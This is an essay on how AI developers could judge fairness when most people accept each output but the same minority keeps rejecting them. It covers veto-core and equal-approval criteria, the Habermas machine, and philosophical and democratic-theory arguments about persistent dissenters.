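Suppose 99 people each delete one of 100 answers, leaving one. In any group of ten, each person has deleted an answer they liked less than the survivor. That leaves at most 89 other answers that all ten could prefer to the survivor, and they would need 90 such answers to block it. The same argument works for a group of any size.

This puts the survivor in the core for the people and answers in the sample. For the result to hold for the whole population and pool, the numbers of sampled answers and judgements must grow roughly with $1/\epsilon^2$, regardless of the population's size. Chooi and colleagues prove that no method can succeed with substantially fewer in the worst case.

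For a tolerance of 0.05 and 95 percent confidence, their formula requires about 48,000 answers and nearly as many judgements. No one can pick the worst of 48,000 answers by eye, and finding it by comparing two at a time would take over a billion comparisons in total. A sample of just 60 answers would probably contain a suitable one, so most of this effort goes into identifying it.

Much smaller samples did well in simulations. Chooi and colleagues had a language model play 100 voters with different backgrounds, write a statement for each, and rank all the statements as each voter would. Each voting rule used only 20 of these voters and 20 of their statements. On abortion, a rule that always picks from the core of this small sample had an average critical epsilon of 0.0008 for the full set. Plurality voting, which picks the statement with the most first places, scored 0.0865. It did worse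 than picking a statement at random on all six topics.

They also asked GPT to write a common-ground statement itself. The table shows the average critical epsilon on abortion, first for a varied set of voters and then for conservatives only.

| Method | Varied voters | Conservative voters |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that picks from the sample's core | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| GPT, told only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 |
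| GPT, also given descriptions of 20 voters | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |

GPT found common ground fairly well among varied voters even when it knew nothing about them, but with conservative voters it did worse than chance unless it had descriptions of them. A critical epsilon of 0.28 for a statement could mean, for example, that 70 percent of the voters preferred the same 58 percent of the statements to it. So the developer can't assume that a statement that sounds like common ground is common ground for the people it affects. Since a language model also played the voters, these results are better evidence about the methods than about what real people would block.

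### The Habermas machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) introduced the Habermas machine, the best-known system for writing shared statements. The members of a small group write down their opinions, and a language model drafts many candidate group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule called the Schulze method picks the winner. The members then criticize the winning statement, and the machine revises it.

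In experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. They judged the machine better at presenting the majority's position, but their ratings showed no significant difference in how well the minority's position was included, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's summary of the study, *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*.

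According to estimates reported in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), the first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, but after the critiques, minority views had more than proportional influence on the text.

Chooi and colleagues object that this result holds only on average across the experiments. A minority could have a strong influence in one discussion and none in the next. The groups also had at most five members, so a lone dissenter made up at least a fifth of the group. The study therefore can't show how a minority of 10 percent would fare.

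Their more basic criticism concerns the Schulze method, which always picks a statement that a majority prefers to each of the others, if there is one. Suppose the candidates are 99 neutral statements, which everyone considers interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. If 51 percent of people prefer the insult, it wins. The method ignores duplicates by design, so the 99 neutral statements count no more than one would. Under the proportional veto core, the 49 percent who prefer the neutral statements would easily block the insult.

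Tessler and colleagues note that developers could replace the voting rule with one that gives minorities more influence. They think good design alone is unlikely to guarantee fairness in any formal sense, and they recommend continued monitoring.

The choice of rule would matter more in a larger deliberation. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in stages. If a minority of 100 people were spread out with one at each table, a majority rule could drop their view at every table, and it would never reach the next stage.

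### Equal approval on both sides

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a criterion called maximum equal approval. Each side of a dispute should approve of the answer at the same rate, and that rate should be as high as possible. Approving means agreeing that the answer fairly includes one's own view among others. The aim is to keep opposing groups using and trusting the same source of information.

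Of the three candidates in the first table, this criterion selects Z, while group-aware consensus selects Y. Five more people in the small group accept Z than accept Y, but 207 fewer in the large group do, and Z's overall acceptance is far below 90 percent. Approval can also be equal across groups but low in both. Stray suggests that on a question such as whether the war in Gaza is a genocide, the best answer might satisfy only 20 percent of each side.

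Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) make the definition precise in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They first discard every answer that could be improved for one side without becoming worse for the other. They then choose the remaining answer with the smallest difference in approval between the sides.

They tested the idea with 7,434 people in the United States and 20 divisive issues, such as gun control and the death penalty. For each issue they took ten questions from Reddit posts, some neutral and some heated. Five AI models answered in their usual way. GPT also wrote two one-sided answers, one for each side, and a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence that favored neither. Each participant stated their position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it.

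On every issue, at least one kind of answer had an average approval score above 0.60 on both sides. The table shows the averages for GPT across all issues.

| GPT's answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Argues for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues. On average, participants' approval of it was less than 10 percent lower than their approval of an answer that took their own side. But the drop was 26 percent among conservatives on abortion and 14 percent among liberals on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these larger drops to people who disapprove of including the other side at all. One participant responded to a balanced answer by writing, "There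 is no place for school vouchers, period."

People were more willing to call an answer fair than to approve of it. When the balanced answer replaced one that took their side, their agreement that the answer was fair fell by at most 2 percent on average. A developer who asks people "Is this fair?" may therefore report a higher figure than one who asks the same people "Do you approve?" about the same answer.

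### What a score of 0.60 hides

The approval scores are average ratings, not shares of people. Participants chose one of five responses, from "strongly disagree" (0) to "strongly agree" (1), in steps of 0.25. A side can average about 0.60 with nobody disapproving, if 60 percent are neutral and 40 percent agree, or with most people disapproving, if 53 percent disagree and 47 percent strongly agree.

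A side's average score would have to be above 0.925 to guarantee that no more than a tenth of that side disapproved, but scores for either side rarely exceeded 0.70. The study therefore shows that balanced answers can be fairly popular with both sides, but it can't show whether any had 90 percent acceptance.

Stray and colleagues also looked at very negative reactions, defined as a participant's average over all seven rating questions being 0.25 or lower. They found more than 2,400, or 8 percent of all cases. The share was 14 percent for one-sided answers and 4 percent for balanced ones.

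These are counts of cases, and each participant contributed four. If the same people reacted badly every time, about 600 of them, or 8 percent of the participants, could account for all 2,400 cases. If nobody reacted badly more than once, the cases would come from 2,400 people, or 32 percent.

An analyst with each participant's ratings could check which is closer to the truth. Ideally, the check would use only the balanced answers, since people can be expected to react badly to an argument for the other side. One answer in eight was balanced, so by chance about 590 participants would have rated two or more balanced answers. If very negative reactions were independent, only about one of those participants would have had two.

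The choice of sides raises the same problem as the choice of groups in group-aware consensus. Stray and colleagues divided people by a single survey question on each issue, so anyone with a third position was put on one of the two sides. They suggest finding the sides from data instead, with a method that represents every sufficiently cohesive group above a certain size. As with the slates of statements in the previous section, a minority of 10 percent would be guaranteed a side only if there were ten sides, and a single answer would then have to satisfy all ten.

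### Just above the line every time

All three criteria judge one output at a time, so a group can fall just short of protection on every output. The developer could apply any of them to 100 outputs in a row, and the same people could still keep rejecting them.

| Criterion | What it allows on every output |
|---|---|
| Group-aware consensus of at least 0.723 | The same 100 people reject it, if they share a group with 300 who accept it |
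| Proportional veto core | A bloc of 100 people gets its 91st choice out of 100 |
| Maximum equal approval | The same 40 percent of each side reject it, if no answer does better on both |

In the second row, the bloc's members prefer only 90 of the 100 answers to the output, and they would need to prefer 91 to block it. If the other 900 people all rank that output first, no other coalition will block it either. The bloc's veto is no stronger on the hundredth output than on the first, even if its members find everything below their tenth choice intolerable.

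A better choice of groups would fix the first row, but not the general problem. Even if a developer made the bloc its own group, a threshold of 0.723 would let the same 27 percent of the bloc reject every output. The developer has to track people across outputs to detect this, as the turn-taking rules do.

### A veto over the whole policy

Another way to account for repetition is to let people veto the system's overall behaviour. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) applies the proportional veto core to policies. A policy sets how often the system takes each action in each situation. A coalition blocks a policy if its members all prefer a large enough share of all possible policies to it.

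Suppose again that 900 people accept only A and 100 accept only B, and that a policy is the share of the time that the system gives B. The minority prefers every policy with a larger share of B. If the share is below 10 percent, the minority prefers more than 90 percent of the possible policies, so it blocks that one. The majority prefers every policy with a smaller share, so it blocks any share above 10 percent because it prefers more than 10 percent of the possible policies. The only share that neither group blocks is exactly 10 percent, the minority's proportional share. Always giving A is the minority's worst policy, so the minority can block it, even though it may be unable to block any single A answer.

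This result depends on how the developer describes the possible policies, even when the people and their views stay the same. Suppose the system answers 100 different prompts equally often and can set a separate share of B for each. If everyone cares only about the overall share of B, the core now gives the minority about 46 percent of the outputs. Most combinations of 100 shares average close to one half, so a policy has to give B about 46 percent of the time before the minority stops preferring more than 90 percent of the alternatives.

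Alamdari and colleagues also study quantile fairness, which gives every person a floor regardless of the size of their group. They prove that there is always a policy that is, for every person, at least as good as about 37 percent of all possible policies. In the dispute between A and B, a policy that gives each answer half the time, as in max-min training, raises this floor to 50 percent. They also ran a small simulation of warehouse monitoring in which each simulated person cared about different warehouses. Maximizing the total reward almost ignored one person, while choosing the policy with the highest floor gave everyone similar results.

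As with taking turns, the per-output guarantee rules out all of these policies for A and B, because each sometimes gives everyone B.

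## Is it unfair if the same people always lose?

When tastes are opposed, turn-taking and vetoes leave the majority with some outputs it likes less, so a developer needs a reason to adopt them. One possible reason is that it is unfair for the same people to lose every time, even if 90 percent of people accept every output.

### The reshuffling argument

The objection rests on two premises:

1. A criterion that counts only how many people accept each output gives the same verdict on any two acceptance tables with the same column totals.
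2. The fixed-bloc and rotating tables have the same column totals, but the fixed-bloc table is less fair.

If both premises are true, the criterion leaves out something that matters to fairness. Premise 1 is arithmetic, as the reshuffling in the first section showed, but premise 2 is a moral claim that philosophers dispute.

A defender of the criterion might reply that fairness means ignoring who does the rejecting. But impartiality requires less than that. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if person $i$ accepts output $j$ and 0 if they reject it. An impartial criterion gives the same verdict when people swap entire rows, using one shuffle $\pi$ for every output. The acceptance count also gives the same verdict when each output has its own shuffle $\pi_j$:

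$$a_{ij}\to a_{\pi(i)\,j}\qquad\text{compared with}\qquad a_{ij}\to a_{\pi_j(i)\,j}$$

Swapping entire rows of the fixed-bloc table only changes which 100 people are in the bloc, while shuffling each column separately can break it up. A developer can therefore treat Alice and Bob as equally important and still care whether all the rejections come from one of them.

Sen and Williams (1982) make a similar objection to utilitarianism in the introduction to *Utilitarianism and beyond*. Adding everyone's welfare into one total leaves out who had which share. They compare this to national petrol consumption statistics, in which individual tanks don't matter. An acceptance count leaves out even more, because it doesn't record how much anyone minds.

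### The position of the worst-off

John Rawls held that inequalities are just only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. He meant this "difference principle" for a society's main institutions and people's prospects over a whole life, so it applies to a chatbot only by analogy. Economists often use a simpler version that compares outcomes only by the welfare of the worst-off person. If welfare depended only on rejections, that version would favour the rotating table, where nobody rejects more than ten outputs.

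The priority view is less extreme. It gives extra weight to people who are badly off without ignoring everyone else. One way is to square each person's number of rejections before adding the squares, so a person's hundredth rejection counts about ten times as much as their tenth.

| | Fixed bloc | Mixed | Rotating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total rejections | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Most rejections by one person | 100 | 82 | 10 |
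| Sum of squared rejections | 1,000,000 | 676,000 | 100,000 |

Both views are about how people's lives go overall. A wealthy person annoyed by a chatbot 100 times may still be much better off than most people, and concern for the worst-off gives little reason to shift that annoyance onto the poor. The argument for shifting the burden is stronger if the dissenters are already disadvantaged, or if the outputs can shape someone's life, as medical advice can.

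### Harsanyi's argument for the highest average

The economist John Harsanyi defends the opposite conclusion in an essay that Sen and Williams reprinted. To judge a society morally, he argues, a person should set aside their actual position and imagine an equal chance of being any of its $n$ members. A rational person would then choose the society with the highest expected utility, where $U_j$ is the utility of member $j$:

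$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}U_j$$

Someone with an equal chance of getting any row of the acceptance table expects ten rejections in each of the fixed-bloc, mixed and rotating cases. If every rejection is equally bad, average utility is the same in all three cases, and that person has no reason to prefer one.

The argument can also favour always giving the majority what it accepts. Suppose 900 people accept only A and 100 accept only B. Over 100 outputs, someone equally likely to be any of these people would expect ten rejections if the system always gave A, and would certainly get 50 if it alternated. A person who considered only the worst position would choose alternating, as in max-min training, but Harsanyi calls that way of choosing "highly irrational".

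However, Harsanyi averages utilities, not acceptances. If 100 rejections are more than ten times as bad for a person as ten, the rotating table has the higher average utility. He infers how much people value things partly from the risks they would take. If someone would rather have ten rejections for certain than a 10 percent chance of 100, this approach implies that 100 are more than ten times as bad for them. His argument therefore supports indifference between the tables only if a person's hundredth rejection is no worse than their first, which we can't determine from acceptance data.

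### Equal chances and equal turns

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that Harsanyi's theory gives no weight to fair chances. Suppose two people have equal claims to something they can't share. Giving it to one of them outright produces the same average as tossing a coin, so Harsanyi's theory ranks the two options equally. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives the other person a "fair shake".

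In *Selecting people randomly*, the philosopher John Broome (1984) argues that utilitarianism can't adequately explain when random selection is fair. He later argued that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, as Spiekermann (2021) describes in *Good reasons for losers*. If people with equal claims can't have equal shares, giving them equal chances is a partial substitute. With 100 outputs, the developer may not need that substitute, because taking turns can give people equal shares.

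A system can be fair in Broome's sense and still serve everyone badly. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes his view that fairness is perfect if all the candidates get the same amount, even if they get nothing. On this view, a system would be perfectly fair if everyone rejected all of its outputs.

Other considerations can also outweigh fairness. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) argues that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that one should save the five anyway because the greater good overrides fairness. Similarly, each time a system gives B instead of A, it loses 800 acceptances overall, which may outweigh the minority's claim to a turn. This reason doesn't apply to the choice between the fixed-bloc and rotating tables, because both contain 90,000 acceptances. The fairness objection is therefore strongest when a developer could spread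 the rejections around without reducing total acceptances.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a fair lottery has to take account of earlier ones (Le Blevennec 2023, *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries*). Gerard Vong has criticized Broome's account, which treats each lottery separately, as unfair when decisions extend over time. If two people toss a coin for each of ten goods, there is a 1 in 512 chance that one of them wins everything, which leaves the other with nothing even though each toss was fair. A lottery that took account of the past would improve the odds of whoever had lost earlier tosses, much as perpetual voting gives extra weight to people who have lost before.

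### Complaints before and after the fact

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism starts from what a developer could justify to each person. An action is right only if it follows from a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. Rüger (2018) explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that people may object only for personal reasons, and that minor complaints from many people don't add up to outweigh one person's serious complaint. In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer (2021) discusses Scanlon's example of Jones, a worker who is getting painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. The broadcaster should rescue him, however many million viewers that upsets.

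Each member of the fixed bloc can complain of 100 rejections. If the developer could produce the rotating table instead, nobody would have more than ten to complain about, so the bloc could reasonably reject the present arrangement. If the only alternative is to give everyone B every time, 900 people would each have as strong a complaint as a bloc member has now. Scanlon lets the larger group decide between equally strong complaints, which favours the majority.

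Contractualists disagree about whether to assess complaints ex ante, by people's prospects before the decision, or ex post, by what eventually happens to them. Frick (2015) defends the ex ante view in *Contractualism and social risk*. Rüger describes Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless doctors choose one of three vaccines.

| Vaccine | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one paralysed leg |
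| 2 | Each child has a separate 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death |
| 3 | 999,000 children stay healthy, and 1,000 whom the doctors can identify die |

On the ex post view, the doctors should choose Vaccine 1, because at least one child will almost certainly die under Vaccine 2, and that child's complaint is greater than a complaint about a paralysed leg. On the ex ante view, they should choose Vaccine 2. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, Vaccine 2 has an expected value of 9.99 for every child and Vaccine 1 a value of 8. After giving Vaccine 2, the doctors can tell any child's family that they did what was in that child's best interest. They couldn't say this to the families of the 1,000 under Vaccine 3, which Frick ranks last.

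Independent rejections resemble Vaccine 2, and a bloc whose members the developer can identify resembles Vaccine 3. The harder case is a bloc that nobody has identified. Rüger adds a similar case, in which a vaccine will fail 1,000 children with a particular genotype, but the doctors have lost the test results that would identify them. As far as anyone knows, each child has a 99.9 percent chance of surviving, so Frick's view permits the vaccine. Rüger objects that losing the results changes nothing that matters, because the same children will die.

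He makes the point more starkly with 26 hostages in glass boxes. A villain will either shoot the one behind ordinary glass, who will die, or shoot at the other 25, whose thicker glass will save their lives but not prevent permanent injuries that lower their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see who is behind the ordinary glass, contractualists save that person. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has an expected well-being of 9.62 if the villain kills the one and 9.52 if he injures the 25, so Frick's view favours letting the one hostage die.

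Under the ex ante view, an AI developer could benefit from not finding out who its persistent dissenters are. Frick partly guards against this by excusing ignorance only when there are justifiable limits on the resources spent on finding out. A developer can begin to look for these dissenters by asking the same raters about several outputs, so it would rarely have that excuse.

The ex post view has difficulties too. Steuwer compares a roulette wheel that is certain to kill one of 40 million Californians with a gas that has a one in 40 million chance of killing them all. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases. But if contractualists discount each complaint by the chance of harm, everyone threatened by the gas has only a trivial complaint, and contractualists can't add up those complaints without also letting the football fans outweigh Jones.

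### Did any lottery take place?

Steuwer thinks the strength of a complaint depends on whether the victim's fate is already settled when the decision is made. He imagines a dust cloud over California that will kill the one resident with a certain genetic predisposition. That person has a full complaint because they face certain death, even though nobody knows who they are. In the roulette wheel case, nobody's fate is settled, so each resident can complain only of a one in 40 million risk.

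The fixed bloc is like the dust cloud. Its members already hold the convictions that will make them reject every output, so their chance of rejecting an output was never really 10 percent. If each rejection depended on a new chance event, the case would be more like the wheel.

Spiekermann argues that the losers of a lottery deserve to be told truthfully that they could easily have won. This is true of a coin toss, because the slightest change in the throw would have reversed the result. He contrasts this with settling a dispute between two 50-year-olds by looking up the lottery numbers that decided where they went to university. Those numbers were random, but with a different number the loser would have studied elsewhere, made different friends and perhaps become a different person, so being told "you could easily have won" would mean little.

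Someone who thinks that eating meat is murder and rejects every answer about beef could have been in the majority only by having different convictions. They might have grown up with other beliefs, but that doesn't mean the developer gave them a fair chance.

A developer can sometimes hold a real lottery. Suppose 1,000 people judge 100 outputs from a system that has two versions, P and Q. One bloc of 100 people rejects everything P writes, a separate bloc of 100 rejects everything Q writes, and everyone else accepts both. A single coin toss between the versions gives each bloc an equal chance, but the losing bloc still rejects all 100 outputs. In his examples, Spiekermann avoids the complaint about repeated use by applying an old draw only once and tossing a coin for later decisions. If the developer tossed a coin for each output, each bloc would reject between 40 and 60 outputs about 96 percent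 of the time. If the versions alternated, each bloc would reject exactly 50. Acceptance is 90 percent for every output with all three methods.

### Losing everywhere

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that a single employer who rejects a qualified applicant for an arbitrary reason usually does the applicant no wrong. But if many employers use the same algorithm, or different ones trained on similar data, the applicant may be unable to find work anywhere, and exclusion on that scale needs a justification. An algorithm can meet standard measures of fairness between groups and still misjudge the same individuals every time.

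One objection is that every imperfect system fails somebody, and a critic can always define the people it failed as a group afterwards. Creel and Hellman agree that failing such a group once is not unfair, but they worry about failing it systematically.

One remedy is to choose at random between equally accurate algorithms. In one example, ten of 1,000 job applicants are qualified. One algorithm finds all the qualified applicants except Juan, and another finds all except Alice, so each is right about 999 people. If 20 employers use the first algorithm, all 20 reject Juan. If each employer picks one of the two at random, the chance that all 20 reject him is about one in a million. Each employer still makes one error, but the errors no longer all fall on Juan. Choosing at random between versions of a chatbot could spread rejections in the same way, but it can't help anyone who rejects every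 version.

The exclusion is more serious when fewer alternatives remain and the opportunity is more important. Someone who dislikes one chatbot's recipes can use another chatbot or a cookbook, but someone whose welfare office uses the chatbot to explain benefits may have no other way to get that explanation.

### Does it matter why someone rejects an output?

Some rejections give a person a weaker claim of unfairness than others. Someone who dislikes every emoji a chatbot chooses has less to complain about than someone who can't use its advice on benefits, even if both reject 100 outputs.

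Other people have what philosophers call expensive tastes, meaning preferences that are unusually costly to satisfy. If someone accepts only answers that a professor has checked, other users could reasonably refuse to pay for the professor. Rawls held that adults share responsibility for the preferences they form. But being outnumbered is different from having an expensive taste. Answers A and B may cost the same to write. The only problem with B is that 900 people who reject it would have to receive it too, and A would have the same problem if the numbers were reversed.

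A person may also reject every output because a machine wrote it. No AI output would suit them, so taking turns can't help. They object to the use of the system, and the developer could address that by letting them opt out or deal with a human instead. An acceptance table that compares only AI outputs leaves out those options.

People who keep losing have the weakest complaint when their demands would wrong others. Harsanyi excludes preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice when he adds up what people want. Sen and Williams describe Mr A, who doesn't want to read a book but wants even more strongly for Ms B not to read it. They argue that his stronger wish need not carry more moral weight, because it concerns her reading rather than his. The same reasoning applies to someone who rejects a chatbot because it gives other people recipes for beef. A developer could abuse this exception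 by calling any inconvenient objection malicious, and Harsanyi concedes that utilitarians still lack a satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate.

### Many small losses or a few grave ones

The size of each loss matters a great deal, as two cases show. In both, the same 100 people out of 1,000 bear all the losses from 100 outputs. In the first case, they dislike the tone of every output, and each person loses 1 point per output. In the second, they accept 98 outputs, but two answers about benefits lead them to miss payments, and each person loses 50 points each time. Each of the 100 people loses 100 points in either case.

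A redesign would remove all these losses but annoy each of the other 900 people 12 times, with a loss of 1 point each time. The new rejections would be spread evenly, with 108 people rejecting each output.

| What the developer compares | Many small losses | A few grave losses |
|---|---|---|
| Total rejections | Keep the system (10,000 against 10,800) | Keep the system (200 against 10,800) |
| Average loss per person | Keep the system (10 points against 10.8) | Keep the system (10 points against 10.8) |
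| Largest total loss for one person | Redesign (100 points against 12) | Redesign (100 points against 12) |
| Largest loss from one output | Tie (1 point against 1) | Redesign (50 points against 1) |

Harsanyi's average and the concern for the worst-off give opposite advice, but each gives the same advice in both cases. Contractualism distinguishes the cases if it judges each output on its own. In the first case, it breaks the tie in favour of the larger number, which slightly favours keeping the system. In the second, the grave losses require the redesign. Counting rejections also distinguishes the cases, but it makes the grave losses look 50 times less important than the small ones. The redesign would also break the per-output guarantee, since only 89.2 percent of people would accept each output.

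A contractualist has good reason to look at each person's whole record instead. Rüger quotes C. S. Lewis's remark that if two people each have a toothache, nobody suffers the sum of the two pains. That is a reason not to add up losses across people, but it doesn't apply to one person's losses, because each member of the fixed bloc experiences all 100 annoyances. On the points scale, those annoyances equal two missed benefit payments, but someone who thinks that no number of annoyances could be that bad might support the redesign only in the case with grave losses.

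## Does 90 percent acceptance give dissenters a reason to go along?

Legitimacy, meaning a right to decide for others, is different from fairness. If a stranger walks into a shared flat and draws up a fair cleaning rota, the residents have no duty to follow it, because the stranger has no right to decide for them. An elected council does have that right, so it can pass an unfair parking rule that drivers still ought to obey.

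The *Democracy* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three senses of legitimate authority. In the weakest sense, a state has legitimate authority if it is morally justified in imposing its rules. In a stronger sense, people also have a duty to obey those rules. In the strongest sense, the state has a right to rule, and citizens owe their obedience to the state itself. A developer with 90 percent acceptance might be justified in releasing a system even if the other 10 percent have no duty to go along with it. Going along could mean continuing to use the system, letting a public office apply its outputs to them, or giving up a campaign to change it.

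### When the same people lose every vote

Democratic theorists use the term "persistent minority" for a group that always loses. Peter Jones gave an example in 1983, which Saunders (2010) retells in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*. Three quarters of a society are "economizers", who always want the cheapest option, and a quarter are "aesthetes", who will pay for trees and clean streets. If they vote on four such questions, the economizers win all four. Saunders thinks this is hardly fair, but he also objects to tossing a coin each time, because a quarter of the people would then expect to win half of the decisions. He writes that a group that knows it will be outnumbered has as much reason to accept majority rule as to accept the toss of a biased coin.

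The legal scholar Lani Guinier argues in *Tests of Political Fairness* that winner-take-all majority rule is unfair when it doesn't promise reciprocity, and that democracy should include "the notion of taking turns". She adds in *51% of the Vote Should Not Mean 100% of Power* that under a permanent majority, the other 49 percent can only hope that the majority will follow the golden rule.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Thomas Christiano holds that people who lose a democratic vote have a reason to obey the decision, even if they still think it is wrong. In his view, people disagree about how to treat each other as equals, and everyone is biased towards their own interests. Giving everyone an equal say treats them as equals in a way they can all see. Citizens who ignore a democratic decision, he argues, put their own judgement above everyone else's and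 so treat the others as inferiors.

This reason fails for a persistent minority, which never gets to correct the majority's biases or to shape the society it lives in. Christiano concludes that democracy loses its authority, at least over that minority. This can happen even when the majority sincerely tries to treat the minority well, if the two groups never agree on what good treatment is. A developer who writes careful, balanced answers that the same people always reject could be in the same position as that majority.

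A larger majority doesn't restore the reason to obey, since a group that always loses by 90 to 10 has no more say than one that always loses by 60 to 40. The fixed bloc also has a further complaint, because its members find every output intolerable, while voters can tolerate a result they voted against.

### Do equal votes give equal power?

Each member of the fixed bloc has one judgement that counts as much as anyone else's, so each has as much voting power as any member of the majority on the Penrose-Banzhaf measure. This measure is the share of all possible combinations of votes in which one person could change the result by voting differently.

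In the fixed-bloc case, exactly 900 of 1,000 people accept each output. If any one of them rejected it, it would miss the 90 percent mark, but a member of the bloc who accepted it would not change the result.

Abizadeh (2021), in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, argues that members of a persistent minority have less power even when no single vote could change the result. He explains why in *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?*, on The Journal of Politics blog, using the example of two assassins who shoot the same victim at the same moment. Each helps cause the death, although neither shot was necessary. Similarly, every vote on the winning side helps cause the result, while votes on the losing side have no effect. People who usually agree with the majority can therefore expect more influence, and Abizadeh concludes that political equality sometimes requires limits on majority rule, such as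 federalism.

Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, test this argument on a society where 2,000,001 white voters always support white supremacy and 1,000,000 black voters always oppose it. If one voter switches sides and nobody else does, the effect is almost the same whether that voter is white or black. Abizadeh's inequality appears only if we assume that whatever persuaded one white voter to switch would also persuade other white voters.

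Ingham and Kolodny reject that way of measuring power. They imagine a boss who threatens to fire anyone who votes for a union, so nobody does. A worker would probably have voted for the union only if the boss had made no threat, and in that case her colleagues would have voted for it too. By Abizadeh's reasoning, she therefore has the power, together with her colleagues, to bring in the union, a conclusion Ingham and Kolodny call "a cruel joke".

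Abizadeh also disagrees with Ingham and Kolodny about which minorities would qualify for help. He defines persistent minorities by social position, such as language, race or class, so that a society doesn't have to compensate libertarians or Bolsheviks for being few. Ingham and Kolodny reply that his reasoning would cover those groups too. The same question arises for AI systems, because the people who keep rejecting outputs may share only a conviction, such as the belief that eating meat is murder.

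The bloc can still complain of powerlessness if Abizadeh is wrong about individuals, because its 100 members can't stop a single output even when they all act together.

### What majoritarians reply

One reply to dissenters is that nobody is owed a victory. Su (2019), in *How to Justify Democracy to the "Constant Losers"*, calls this view pure proceduralism. On this view, a group that keeps losing is unlucky, but the procedure still treats its members as equals because everyone's vote counts the same. Su objects that bad luck doesn't explain why some groups have no hope of ever winning. The reply is also weaker for a survey than for an election, because most of the people an AI system affects are never asked, and a random sample gives them only an equal chance of being asked, not a vote.

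Equal influence doesn't require majority rule, either. Saunders describes lottery voting, in which everyone votes and one randomly drawn ballot determines the outcome. Each person has the same chance of being decisive, and a tenth of the population would win about a tenth of the decisions.

A more serious worry is that protecting a minority may let it rule everyone else. In *When Should the Majority Rule?*, Levitsky and Ziblatt (2025) argue that legislative majorities must be able to pass ordinary laws. They criticize the US Senate filibuster because it in effect requires a supermajority for most laws, which lets a partisan minority block what the majority wants. They add that such rules have often protected powerful groups, such as slaveholders in the American South or the military in Chile and Thailand.

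The 90 percent guarantee is a supermajority rule, so it already favours people who want to block outputs. Among 1,000 people, 101 can stop an output that the other 899 accept. The fixed bloc of 100 would need only one more member to veto every output. Supermajority rules also favour the status quo. If the developer keeps the old version of a system whenever a new one falls short of 90 percent, people who like the old version can keep it by rejecting every replacement.

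A higher threshold can even weaken a small minority. McGann (2002), in *The tyranny of the super majority*, gives an example with eight voters in groups of three, three and two. When five votes are enough, any two groups can form a majority, so the group of two has as much bargaining power as either larger group. When six are needed, the two larger groups can pass a proposal together, but neither can do so with the group of two, which therefore loses all its influence.

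Majoritarians can also deny that anyone always loses. Stojanović (2026), in *Direct democratic majority rule as a permanent solution*, argues that with frequent referendums, nobody will be in the minority on every question, because people have several identities. Similarly, someone who rejects most answers about diet might accept most answers about immigration. This would be a good answer to dissenters if different people rejected outputs on different topics, but a developer can't assume that without published figures on repeated rejection.

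### Accepted or acceptable?

Some philosophers would not count everyone's objections. John Rawls held that the rules of a society should rest on principles that all reasonable people can accept. Reasonable people, in this sense, propose only terms that others who do the same could also accept. David Estlund's account of democracy includes what Saunders calls a "qualified acceptability requirement", which likewise gives weight only to objections from qualified points of view.

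Acceptability in Rawls's sense is a moral standard, while acceptance is a fact about what people tolerate, so an output can meet either one without the other. If 95 percent of people accept an answer that advises employers not to promote members of a religious minority, it passes the 90 percent test but isn't acceptable, because the minority could reasonably reject it. An answer that explains how the same minority can register a place of worship fails the test if 30 percent of people reject it because they want the religion banned, but their objection gives no reason to withhold it.

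Acceptability therefore protects minorities from a prejudiced majority, which an acceptance count can't do. Its weakness is that someone has to decide who is reasonable. Suppose 900 people accept an output and 100 reject it. If the developer dismisses 60 of the rejecters as unreasonable, acceptance rises from 90 to almost 96 percent, even though nobody has changed their mind.

The definition doesn't settle every case. People who would deny others beef recipes are imposing their own view, but they can still reasonably object to a public policy that assumes eating meat isn't wrong. Critics of Rawls also ask why keeping your deepest convictions out of politics is any less of a burden than being outvoted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who do so may have to live in a society that doesn't meet their standards.

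### What a survey leaves out

Dissenters might go along because so many people are unlikely to be wrong. Condorcet's jury theorem supports this in some cases. If 1,001 people each have an independent 55 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority will be right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But the theorem requires a correct answer and independent judgements. It might apply to whether a chatbot has explained a benefits rule correctly, if the raters know enough about the rule. It can't show that a person is mistaken about what they find tolerable.

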